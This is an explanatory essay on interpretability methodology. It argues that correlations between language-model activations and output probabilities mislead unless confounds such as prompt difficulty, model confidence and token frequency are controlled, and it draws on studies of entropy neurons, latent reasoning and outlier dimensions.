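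But the class whose accuracy falls most when a unit is ablated isn't always the class that the unit responds to, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out when they discuss this result in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. A unit that correlates highly with one output may therefore matter more to a different one.

Leavitt and Morcos also thought that removing units from a finished network was too limited a test. Several units might do the same job, in which case removing any one of them would change little. And removal cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss that the network learns to minimise:

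$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective if the network is to classify anything.

In ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22, and test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was pushed even lower. In a different network trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and reduced accuracy by roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and in ResNet18 the strongest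 reward brought it down to about 25%.

A network might avoid the penalty by spreading the same class information across combinations of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum generally fell too, but it barely changed in the last two convolutional layers before the output.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is strong evidence that selectivity, which is easy to find in ordinary networks, needn't be what makes them work. It is weaker evidence about any particular network, since a network that can learn to perform well without selective units may still rely on them if training doesn't penalise them. They also note that they tested only image classifiers.

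### Pearl's three levels

Recent critics tend to make the argument in terms borrowed from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues use his three levels of causal question. The lowest, association, is about whether two things go together. The next, intervention, is about what happens when someone changes one of them. The highest, the counterfactual, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

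In both versions of the example, the neuron's activation $x$ correlates with the "return" logit $y$, but changing $x$ changes $y$ in only one of them. In the table, the shared-cause column uses $x = c + e_x$ and $y = c + e_y$, so $x$ has no effect on $y$. The other column uses $y = 0.8x + e$.

| Level | Question | Shared cause | $x$ drives $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | What is the average $y$ on prompts where $x$ happens to be 2? | 1.6 | 1.6 |
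| Intervention | What is the average $y$ if a researcher sets $x$ to 2 on every prompt? | 0 | 1.6 |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt with $x = 2$ and $y = 1.5$, what would $y$ have been if $x$ had been 0? | 1.5 | −0.1 |

To answer the counterfactual question, we first find the value of $e$ for that prompt. If $x$ drives $y$, then $e = 1.5 - 0.8 \times 2 = -0.1$. We then set $x$ to 0, keep $e$ the same, and recompute $y$.

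Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into levels and hold that evidence from one level cannot support a claim at a higher one. They place correlation analysis on the lowest level, along with probing, which means training a classifier to read a property from the activations. In their example, an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request. A researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal.

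A survey of 186 published claims suggests that people often overlook this limit. About 36 of the claims rested on observation alone, and 23 of those, close to two-thirds, used words such as "encodes" or "computes", which the survey assigns to the highest level. The proportion is rough because language models graded the claims, with some human checks, and their ratings of claim strength agreed only moderately.

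They also hold that activation patching usually reaches only the middle level, because a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. This seems too strict for a question about one activation in one run. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with every earlier computation identical, change only that activation, and observe the new output. The stricter standard makes more sense for a claim about a concept such as honesty, since a vector that stands for honesty may also represent other things, but a correlation stays on the lowest level in both cases.

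### Patterns that appear without the mechanism

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) make a similar case by experiment. They studied latent reasoning models, which don't write out their intermediate steps as text. Before it answers, such a model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as the next input, several times. These vectors, called latent thoughts, are another route by which a late layer can influence an early one at a later position.

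Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in these vectors when a model called Coconut followed a chain of linked statements to a target. After each latent thought, they measured the probabilities the model would give to the possible next links. With each thought, the probability of the correct link rose and the entropy fell, meaning that the model spread its probability over fewer options. They took this as a sign that Coconut explores several paths at once and gradually drops the wrong ones.

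Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the same sequence of lessons but no feedback. In place of latent thoughts, it had filler tokens that couldn't carry a result forward in the proposed way. The control showed the same pattern, but the pattern reversed when they kept the feedback and disrupted the order of the lessons. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on the feedback that was supposed to explain it.

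A similar result appeared in arithmetic. Researchers could decode the latent thoughts of another model, CODI, into the intermediate results of a calculation, as if the model were using a scratchpad. But the control without feedback produced matching intermediate results more often than CODI did.

They then removed the latent thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Linked statements | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
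|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, disturbed lessons | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Control with filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the linked statements, where Coconut showed the pattern that looked like a search, removing the thoughts made almost no difference. Coconut might have switched to another method once the thoughts were gone, so the researchers also ran it on a prompt with a different answer and copied in the thoughts from the original run. This did nothing to restore the original output. On arithmetic, Coconut depended heavily on its thoughts, and copying them in restored much of the original output.

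These patterns came from readings of whole vectors, not from correlating one dimension with an output probability, but the same reasoning applies to such correlations. The control is useful because it lets a researcher test a pattern without intervening on anything. If the pattern also appears in a model without the proposed mechanism, it is poor evidence for that mechanism. The models were small, mostly versions of GPT-2 with six latent thoughts, so the particular results may not hold for larger ones.

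In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), the independent researcher Kshirsagar found a related result in a larger model, which had 14 billion parameters and was trained to play chess using latent thoughts. In the final version, 61% of the model's moves were legal. Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector, the same for every board, made no detectable difference, and removing them did only mild harm. Replacing them with zeros reduced legal moves to 9%, but because the model managed fairly well without any thoughts, this drop may have been a reaction to an input unlike anything it met in training. The variation in thoughts between boards seemed not to matter, so a strong correlation between a thought and the board position would have been misleading about how the model chose its moves.

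### What a correlation still rules out

The usual reply is that a correlation still narrows the possible explanations, even if it can't settle which one is true. If it holds on fresh prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the activation comes before the output at the same token, the output can't have caused it. Three explanations remain, few enough to test: the dimension affects the output, something else affects both, or the researcher's choice of prompts created the link. The critics mostly accept this. Aswal and colleagues write that readable coordinates "can propose computational variables", but ask for interventions before anyone calls them mechanisms.

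The reply is right about dimensions that correlate with output probability, but it is much less informative about those that don't. A researcher who tests only the most strongly correlated dimensions will miss any that are constant across prompts or whose effect another component offsets, even if the output depends heavily on them.

Some researchers go further and say that the mechanism matters less than whether a method works. Neel Nanda and others hold a version of this view and would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a test carries over to new conditions only if the test has ruled out explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. In the example of the neuron and the "return" logit, if all the new prompts look equally like code, $c$ no longer varies, and the correlation in the shared-cause version drops from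 0.8 to zero.

When researchers can measure $c$, they can improve correlational evidence by comparing prompts on which $c$ is the same. If $x$ and $y$ are correlated only because $c$ affects both, the correlation should disappear. If $c$ affects $y$ only through $x$, with $y = 0.8x + e$, a correlation of about 0.51 should remain. This comparison can separate the two explanations without any intervention, but only for a shared cause that someone has thought of and can measure. For output probabilities, two obvious candidates are the prompt's difficulty and the predicted token's frequency.

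## Prompt difficulty and model confidence as confounds

A language model usually gives the right answer a higher probability on an easy prompt than on a hard one. Easy prompts also tend to be shorter and to resemble more of the model's training text, and these differences shift activations throughout the model. A dimension that tracks ease will therefore correlate with the probability of every correct answer, such as "Paris" on a question about France or "eight" on a question about spiders. A researcher who tested it only on questions about France could mistake it for a dimension that represents Paris.

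Models seem to register difficulty before they write anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the first word of the answer. A linear probe predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard people find the problems, and of 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model succeeds. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a similar probe on trivia questions to predict whether the coming answer would be right. The probe also worked on quite different sets of factual questions, and its score correlated strongly with whether a model replied "I don't know".

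These probes combine many coordinates, but a weighted sum can correlate with difficulty only if at least one of its coordinates does. So these models must have single dimensions that correlate with difficulty, and a search for dimensions that correlate with the probability of the right answer will tend to find them.

### Pooling easy and hard prompts

Difficulty can even reverse the sign of a correlation. In this invented example, three prompts are hard and three are easy:

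| Prompt | Activation | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Hard 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Hard 3 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Easy 1 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Easy 2 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Easy 3 | 6 | 0.75 |

Among the hard prompts, the probability falls by 0.05 each time the activation rises by 1, so $r$ is exactly −1. The same is true among the easy prompts, but $r$ for all six prompts together is about +0.80.

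To see where the +0.80 comes from, we can split the top of the formula for $r$ into two parts. The easy prompts have a higher mean activation than the hard ones (5 against 2) and a higher mean probability (0.80 against 0.25), and this gap between the groups contributes 2.475. The pattern inside the groups contributes only −0.20. The total is 2.275, and

$$r = \frac{2.275}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 0.46375}} \approx 0.80$$

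Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If the pattern inside the groups reflects a real effect, a researcher who raised the activation because of the overall correlation of +0.80 would make the right answer less likely.

Benchmarks nearly always mix easy and hard questions, and mixing different types of text causes the same problem. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's output at each token. The median was 0.02 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, and the two sets of values hardly overlapped. If a researcher pools chat replies with web pages, any dimension that responds to chat formatting will correlate with the model's confidence, whatever else it does.

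### Adjusting for difficulty

If the researcher has a measure of difficulty for each prompt, the simplest remedy is a partial correlation. Let $a$ be the activation, $p$ the output probability and $d$ the ease of the prompt. Then

$$r_{ap \cdot d} = \frac{r_{ap} - r_{ad}\, r_{pd}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ad}^2)(1 - r_{pd}^2)}}$$

One gets the same number by fitting a straight line that predicts $a$ from $d$ and another that predicts $p$ from $d$, then correlating the residuals. Suppose the activation and the probability have a correlation of 0.60, and ease correlates 0.75 with both. The numerator is $0.60 - 0.5625 = 0.0375$ and the denominator is $1 - 0.5625 = 0.4375$, so the partial correlation is about 0.09. Ease alone would produce a correlation of 0.5625, which is nearly all of the original 0.60. In the example with six prompts, adjusting for the group changes the correlation from +0.80 back to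 −1.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) adjusted for prompt length when predicting from a 2,560-dimensional activation vector whether a model's code would pass its tests. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The researchers therefore fitted a line from prompt length to each coordinate and kept only the residuals. They fitted the lines on the training tasks alone to keep information about the test tasks out of the adjustment. This method removes only the part of each activation that varies linearly with length, and two prompts of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

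Length is a poor stand-in for difficulty, and a poor stand-in leaves confounding behind. Suppose that ease correlates 0.75 with both activation and probability and is the only reason they go together, so that $r$ is $0.75 \times 0.75$, or about 0.56. Adjusting for true ease would bring it to zero. But suppose the researcher has only a rough rating, which correlates 0.8 with true ease and is otherwise random noise. The rating then correlates 0.6 with each of the other two, and the partial correlation is

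$$\frac{0.5625 - 0.36}{1 - 0.36} \approx 0.32$$

That leaves a respectable-looking correlation "after controlling for difficulty", although the dimension has no connection with the output apart from difficulty.

Whether the model answered correctly is an especially crude measure of difficulty because it has only two values. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that, among competition mathematics problems a model had answered correctly, the model still showed more signs of uncertainty on those that people found harder. Its answers to the harder problems changed more when the problems were slightly altered. Comparing only correct answers therefore does not hold difficulty constant.

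*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much a stronger baseline can matter. Kirin trained a probe on a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The probe used activations from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer to a logic puzzle would be right. Its AUC was 0.758, while the model's confidence in the tokens it had written gave 0.515, close to guessing. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that combined token confidence with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Adding the activations improved this baseline by about 0.05, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the improvement was real.

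Adjusting for the model's own entropy, which is precise and available from every run, can hide a real effect because the dimension may act on the output by changing the entropy. Suppose a neuron correlates 0.6 with entropy, entropy correlates −0.9 with the probability of the top token, and the neuron affects that probability only through entropy. The correlation between the neuron and the probability is then −0.54. Adjusting for entropy reduces it to zero, and the researcher discards a neuron that does control the model's confidence.

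The numbers would be the same if some outside cause had raised both the entropy and the activation, so the researcher can't use them to decide whether to adjust for entropy without knowing which came first. It is therefore safer to adjust for things the model under study can't influence, such as prompt length, human ratings, or how often other models get the question right. These will be noisier than the model's own entropy, so they will leave more confounding behind. I see no way to avoid that trade-off with correlations alone.

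### Matched prompts and other tokens

Researchers can control for difficulty without measuring it by comparing equally difficult prompts. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right ending becomes "John", but the length, the grammar and presumably the difficulty stay the same. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) used 480 prompts of this type to compare two patching methods. They paired each prompt with versions that had the names in other orders, kept the number of tokens fixed, and scored the results by logit difference.

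The same design works for correlations. If the activation is $a = \lambda d + u$, where $u$ is everything apart from difficulty, then within a matched pair

$$a_1 - a_2 = (\lambda d + u_1) - (\lambda d + u_2) = u_1 - u_2$$

Researchers can control for difficulty without measuring it by comparing matched prompts. They take the difference in activation between the two prompts in each pair and correlate it with the difference in output, so the difficulty that the prompts share cancels out. Log-odds are a better measure of output than probability, because probability saturates on easy prompts and the size of the differences would again depend on difficulty. Matched prompts tend to be short and artificial, so the result may not hold on ordinary text.

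One can also hold difficulty fixed by comparing answers to the same question instead of matching prompts. Kirin did this with only 73 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong, and found that the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A separate language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of what the probe picked up was probably visible in the text.

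Even when answers are matched by question, the model's judgement of its own answer remains a confound. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question, picked one right and one wrong, and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. Lu then averaged the difference in activations between right and wrong answers to the same question, which cancels any constant contribution from the question. Researchers would usually interpret the resulting direction as representing correctness.

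Lu then tested the direction on cases where the model misjudges its own answer. For example, the model might answer 197 to 14 × 14 and judge that correct, or give a right answer and then reject it. A direction taken from one subject, either mathematics or film trivia, and applied to the other ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, across four models. Lu also built separate directions for the model's judgement and for correctness, and the judgement direction still transferred better after he adjusted the scores for answer length and average log-probability. He used only cases in which the model was fairly sure of its judgement, so the results don't show how common such misjudgements are. They do suggest that a correlation with correctness, such as the one Cho and colleagues used to select features, may largely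 be a correlation with the model's judgement.

Another way to check a claim about a particular token is to look at the probabilities of other tokens. If a dimension is specific to "Paris", it should correlate with the probability of "Paris" where Paris is the answer, and much less with the probability of "Rome" where Rome is the answer. If the two correlations are about equal, the dimension more likely tracks how easy the prompt is or how confident the model is. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) used the same idea in an intervention. Steering a set of neurons to make a model default to a chosen language lowered the entropy of its output by 0.19, and the model scored 0.78 for use of that language. A control that lowered the entropy by the same amount in another way scored only 0.32, so a general change in confidence can't account for the result.

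Within a single prompt, researchers usually compare the right answer with a rival by taking the difference between their logits. This removes a constant added to both logits, but not a factor that multiplies both, and some neurons have almost exactly this scaling effect. If every logit halves, a difference of 4 becomes 2, although the model still prefers the same token.

### Entropy neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that increasing the activation of a few neurons in GPT-2's last layer had an unusually large effect on entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how these "entropy neurons" function in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Their account is probably the best available example of a mechanism for confidence at the level of single neurons.

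Each of the neurons adds a long vector to the residual stream. Training penalises large weights, so the vector ought to be useful for something. But when Stolfo and colleagues multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promote, the effect was small and nearly the same for every token, so it could hardly change the probabilities.

The entropy neurons have little effect on the logits because they write almost entirely into directions of the residual stream that barely affect them. Stolfo and colleagues broke GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix down into 768 directions, as many as the residual stream has dimensions, and ordered them by how strongly each one affects the logits. The strength drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen, which are the directions these neurons write into.

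They affect the output through LayerNorm, the normalisation step just before the unembedding. Leaving out some learned constants, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\text{sd}(x)}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\text{sd}(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates. When an entropy neuron adds a long vector in the unread directions, the standard deviation rises, and LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. The part of the vector that the unembedding does read gets smaller, and so all the logits shrink together.

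Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model is much less confident, but the same token is still the most likely.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its mean activation and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this with the LayerNorm scale frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could only affect the logits directly. Freezing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in the Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models, up to 7 billion parameters. They also described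 "token frequency neurons", which affect confidence through a different mechanism.

An entropy neuron's activation can correlate with the probability of "Paris" even though the neuron has nothing to do with Paris in particular. Changing the activation does change that probability, so it is true that the neuron has a causal effect, but it would change the probability of "Rome" or "eight" in the same way. An ablation that measures only one token's probability would therefore be as misleading as the correlation. Researchers have to check whether the neuron changes which token is most probable, which entropy neurons rarely do.

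One of these neurons also seems to be a real case in which the correlation has the wrong sign. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences in which 100 tokens of text appeared twice. During the second copy, the model could predict the next token by looking back at the first, so its entropy fell sharply, while the activation of neuron 2378 in the last layer rose. When the researchers held the neuron at its average level from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron was therefore making the model *less* confident, presumably as a hedge against being confidently wrong, which is why it is active when confidence is high. Going by the correlation over such sequences, one would conclude that it makes the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues didn't compute this correlation, but its sign follows from the two averages they report, unless the pattern within each copy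 outweighs the difference between the copies.

### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni and colleagues built such models from GPT-2 by replacing each LayerNorm's standard deviation, which varies from token to token, with a fixed average. They fine-tuned the model after each replacement, and its performance fell only slightly.

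They then identified the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, which were the same before and after the change, and set each to its mean activation. This raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the model without LayerNorm. A control model, fine-tuned for as long with LayerNorm in place, showed a weaker effect than the original, so fine-tuning accounts for part of the decline. But only removing LayerNorm eliminated the effect, as expected from Stolfo and colleagues' account.

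The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. The average entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabling neurons that raise entropy should lower it, but Baroni and colleagues think the drop is too large to be explained by these neurons alone. They suggest that other parts of the model may have become worse at handling uncertainty.

Other evidence also suggests that entropy neurons are only part of how models set their confidence. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared three models before and after post-training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The assistant could still use these neurons differently, but changes in the neurons themselves are unlikely to cause the overconfidence.

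Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for confidence earlier in the network, in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted activation vectors at layer 21 by the entropy of the model's output and averaged the vectors in each bin. The averages formed an orderly curve from low entropy to high, but steering the model's activations towards any point on the curve barely changed the entropy. They did the same with *surprise*, a measure of how unlikely the latest input token was according to the model's previous prediction. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. So choosing dimensions by their correlation with entropy could easily have picked out ones that have little effect on it.

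### Counting active neurons

In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) correlated confidence with the number of active neurons instead of a single neuron's activation. They had Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, write 64 solutions to each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and divided each solution into chunks of 32 tokens. For each chunk they recorded the number of active neurons, the average entropy of the output, and its average self-certainty, another measure of confidence based on token probabilities. The number of active neurons correlated positively with entropy and negatively with self-certainty, so the model tended to use more neurons when it was less confident. Both correlations were statistically significant, but with so many chunks even a weak correlation would be significant.

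A neuron counts as active for a token if its direct contribution to that token's logit is among the largest, with a cutoff at about the top 500. Every token therefore has roughly the same number of active neurons, and the count for a chunk depends on how much the set changes from one token to the next. Repetitive text, such as a line of algebra copied out with one term changed, would presumably have both a low count and low entropy. The type of text could then explain the correlation even if the number of active neurons has no effect on confidence. Chen and colleagues didn't ablate anything, so their results can't show whether there is an effect.

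Chen and colleagues found a practical use for the count of active neurons that controls for problem difficulty. From 64 solutions to each problem, they chose the one with the fewest active neurons. Because they compared solutions to the same problem, the choice couldn't just favour easy problems. On two years of competition problems, the chosen solutions were right 85.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average solution, a large gain, though on only 60 problems. On programming tasks, the same rule did slightly worse than the average, with 92.7% against 96.0% on one benchmark and 58.1% against 61.9% on another. Chen and colleagues suggest that good code draws on a wider range of knowledge. That may be right, but it means that a low count is not a general sign of a good answer.

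### Confidence in words

A model can also state its confidence when asked, but this verbal confidence is only loosely related to the probability the model gives its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence on a verbal scale. Six measures based on the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.32. A dimension that tracks one kind of confidence may therefore have little to do with the other. Both kinds also differ from correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found in four models that stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct.

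Kumaran and colleagues then found that the ratings depend mainly on activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model gives its rating. Replacing the activation there with an average, at around layer 25, partly disrupted the rating, but doing the same one token later had no effect. They also copied the line-break activation from a question the model answered with low confidence into a high-confidence run. This lowered the stated confidence more than a swap between two high-confidence runs did.

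The swap doesn't fully separate confidence from difficulty, since the questions on which the model is unsure will mostly be the harder ones. The researchers may have copied something closer to "this is a hard question" than "this answer may be wrong". Another of their experiments helps a little to separate the two. Blocking the flow of information from the answer's tokens to the line break changed the stated rating in about 20% of cases, so the activation depends at least partly on the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports related evidence from multiple-choice questions. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted almost nothing about the model's confidence, whereas activations after the options predicted a good deal. If confidence reflected only how hard the question seemed, the earlier activations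 should have predicted it too.

Probes could decode the model's confidence from its activations at the token after the line break, but steering, patching and ablation at that token did not change the rating. Information about confidence was therefore present where the model made no detectable use of it. This is the most useful result for judging correlations, because a researcher who recorded activations only at that token would have found a good correlation without finding the mechanism that produces the rating.

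Other tests found small parts of a model that do control the confidence it expresses. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence ratings to a compact circuit and made them more accurate by intervening on it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) studied prompts on which a model should express possibility and suppressed the 20 features most specific to them. The model got 99% of these prompts right when the researchers suppressed random features instead. As they turned the 20 features down in four equal steps, the figure fell to 69%, 39%, 16% and 0%, by which point the model was making flat assertions.

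They then did the same on prompts that called for certainty, suppressing the 20 features most specific to it, and the model still got every prompt right. The researchers' explanation is that certainty is the model's default and is spread over many features, so no small group is essential. If so, a feature could correlate with certainty and help produce it, yet show no effect when removed.

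## Token frequency as a confound

Some tokens are fairly likely almost everywhere. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens in a text, a well-trained model's probability for "the", averaged over every position in the text, should be close to 5%. If the average were only 3%, the model could reduce its loss by raising the logit of "the" slightly at every position. In general,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(t) \approx f(t)$$

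where $p_i(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $f(t)$ is the token's share of the text.

Being common raises a token's probability most when the model is unsure. Stolfo and colleagues compared the output of Pythia 410M with the token frequencies in its training text, which are what a model would predict if it ignored the prompt. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The KL divergence had a correlation of −0.63 with the entropy of the output, so the less confident the model was, the closer its output tended to be to the token frequencies. On a hard question, a common answer such as "water" will therefore get more probability than a rare one such as "zirconium" just because it is common.

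A dimension that tracks token frequency can seem to represent one particular token. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens, "the", "of", "Paris" and "Rome", and each has a probability of 0.25 when one dimension's activation is 0. That dimension adds twice its activation to the logits of "the" and "of", and subtracts the same amount from the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". When its activation rises to 0.5, the probabilities of "the" and "of" each rise to 0.44, and those of "Paris" and "Rome" each fall to 0.06. A researcher who recorded only the probability of "the" would find a strong positive correlation and might call this a "the" dimension.

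Checking a second token can expose a dimension that tracks confidence, but it exposes one that tracks token frequency only if the second token is about as common as the first. If a researcher mistook a frequency dimension for a "the" dimension and checked it against "Rome", the correlation would have the opposite sign, which would look like even better evidence that the dimension is specific to "the". Checking it against "of", which is about as common as "the", would reveal the mistake.

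### The token just read and the token predicted

At each position, the token the model has just read and the token it predicts next can differ in frequency. "The" is extremely common, but the noun that follows it is usually much rarer, and after the noun there is often a comma or "of". A dimension that tracks the frequency of the input token could therefore correlate negatively with the frequency of the predicted token. A reported correlation "with token frequency" may refer to either token, but only the predicted token's frequency is directly connected to output probability.

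### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of predicted frequency. It covers dimensions with unusually large activations in the last layer, just before the unembedding.

Macocco and colleagues took 50,000 fragments of 101 words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model read the first 100 words of a fragment and predicted the first token of the last word. They then ranked the absolute values of the layer's activations across all dimensions and fragments, and called the top 1% extreme. An outlier dimension is one whose median activation is extreme, so it has extreme values on at least half of the fragments. The eight models had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions each, out of several thousand.

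The researchers set all of a model's outlier dimensions to zero and measured its accuracy, the number of distinct tokens it predicted over the 50,000 fragments, and the rank correlation between how common a token is in WikiText and how often the model predicts it. Each pair of figures in the table gives the value before and after zeroing.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Distinct tokens predicted | Rank correlation with corpus frequency |
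|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 → 34.3 | 7,504 → 11,116 | 0.70 → 0.53 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 → 41.9 | 6,334 → 7,098 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 → 41.8 | 8,034 → 12,030 | 0.71 → 0.58 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 → 41.0 | 8,317 → 13,320 | 0.74 → 0.59 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 → 32.2 | 8,171 → 11,233 | 0.71 → 0.52 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 → 42.5 | 7,911 → 9,026 | 0.70 → 0.67 |
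| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 → 48.0 | 8,229 → 8,539 | 0.72 → 0.71 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 → 30.2 | 8,029 → 1,821 | 0.71 → 0.70 |

In the first five models, zeroing a few dozen dimensions made the model less accurate and its predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In pythia-12b, the median probability of the correct token fell from about 0.15 to 0.06. The model's preference for common tokens also weakened. It predicted a token ten times as common in WikiText about 22 times as often before zeroing, but only five or six times as often afterwards.

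They also did the reverse, zeroing every dimension except the outliers. With only 36 of its 5,120 dimensions left, pythia-12b predicted 195 distinct tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments. Its predictions were still correct 4.7% of the time, which is not very surprising because "the" and "a" together are the correct answer for 7.5% of the fragments.

### Why the correlations weren't enough

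Macocco and colleagues correlated each dimension with token frequency, rather than output probability, in two ways. They first took the Spearman correlation between the dimension's activation at the last token of each fragment and the corpus frequency of the token the model predicted. This correlation was close to zero for most ordinary dimensions but sizeable for many of the outliers, positive for some and negative for others. They then used the unembedding matrix, which has one weight for each pair of token and dimension. They correlated each dimension's weights with the frequencies of the tokens, and the outliers again stood out from the other dimensions.

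They describe these results as "suggestive, but not enough to uncover the specific mechanics". A dimension affects a token's logit through its activation multiplied by the token's weight, so an activation of −20 with a weight of −0.1 raises the logit by 2, just as an activation of 20 with a weight of 0.1 does. The sign of the activation's correlation with frequency therefore doesn't settle which tokens the dimension promotes. Several dimensions can also cancel each other out. To find the combined effect, the researchers split the logit of token $t$ into two sums:

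$$z_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i u_{ti} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i u_{ti}$$

Here $c_i$ is the activation of dimension $i$, $u_{ti}$ is the weight for token $t$ on that dimension, and $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions. The split is exact because the logit is the sum of these products.

When pythia-12b predicted one of the common tokens that its 36 outlier dimensions favour, those dimensions contributed about as much to the token's logit as the other 5,084 combined. The model still predicts other tokens, perhaps because the outliers raise the logit of "the" where it fits and lower it where it doesn't, or perhaps because they always raise it and the remaining dimensions outweigh them when necessary.

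Macocco and colleagues looked at text fragments where the model predicted tokens that it chooses equally often with and without the outlier dimensions, such as "States". Even there, the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", roughly as much as when the model predicted "the". The model still predicted "States" because the other dimensions raised its logit by more. The outliers therefore work much like a constant term that favours common words. Some of the model's largest parameters are also on these dimensions, including 20 of the 39 largest biases in the final normalisation step, and a bias adds the same amount whatever the prompt.

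A constant contribution can't affect a correlation, so the correlations between the outliers and frequency must come from variation around each dimension's average. But most of the push towards "the" seems to come from the average itself. Zeroing the dimensions removes both the average and the variation. Setting them to their averages would remove only the variation, and so would test more directly what the correlations measure.

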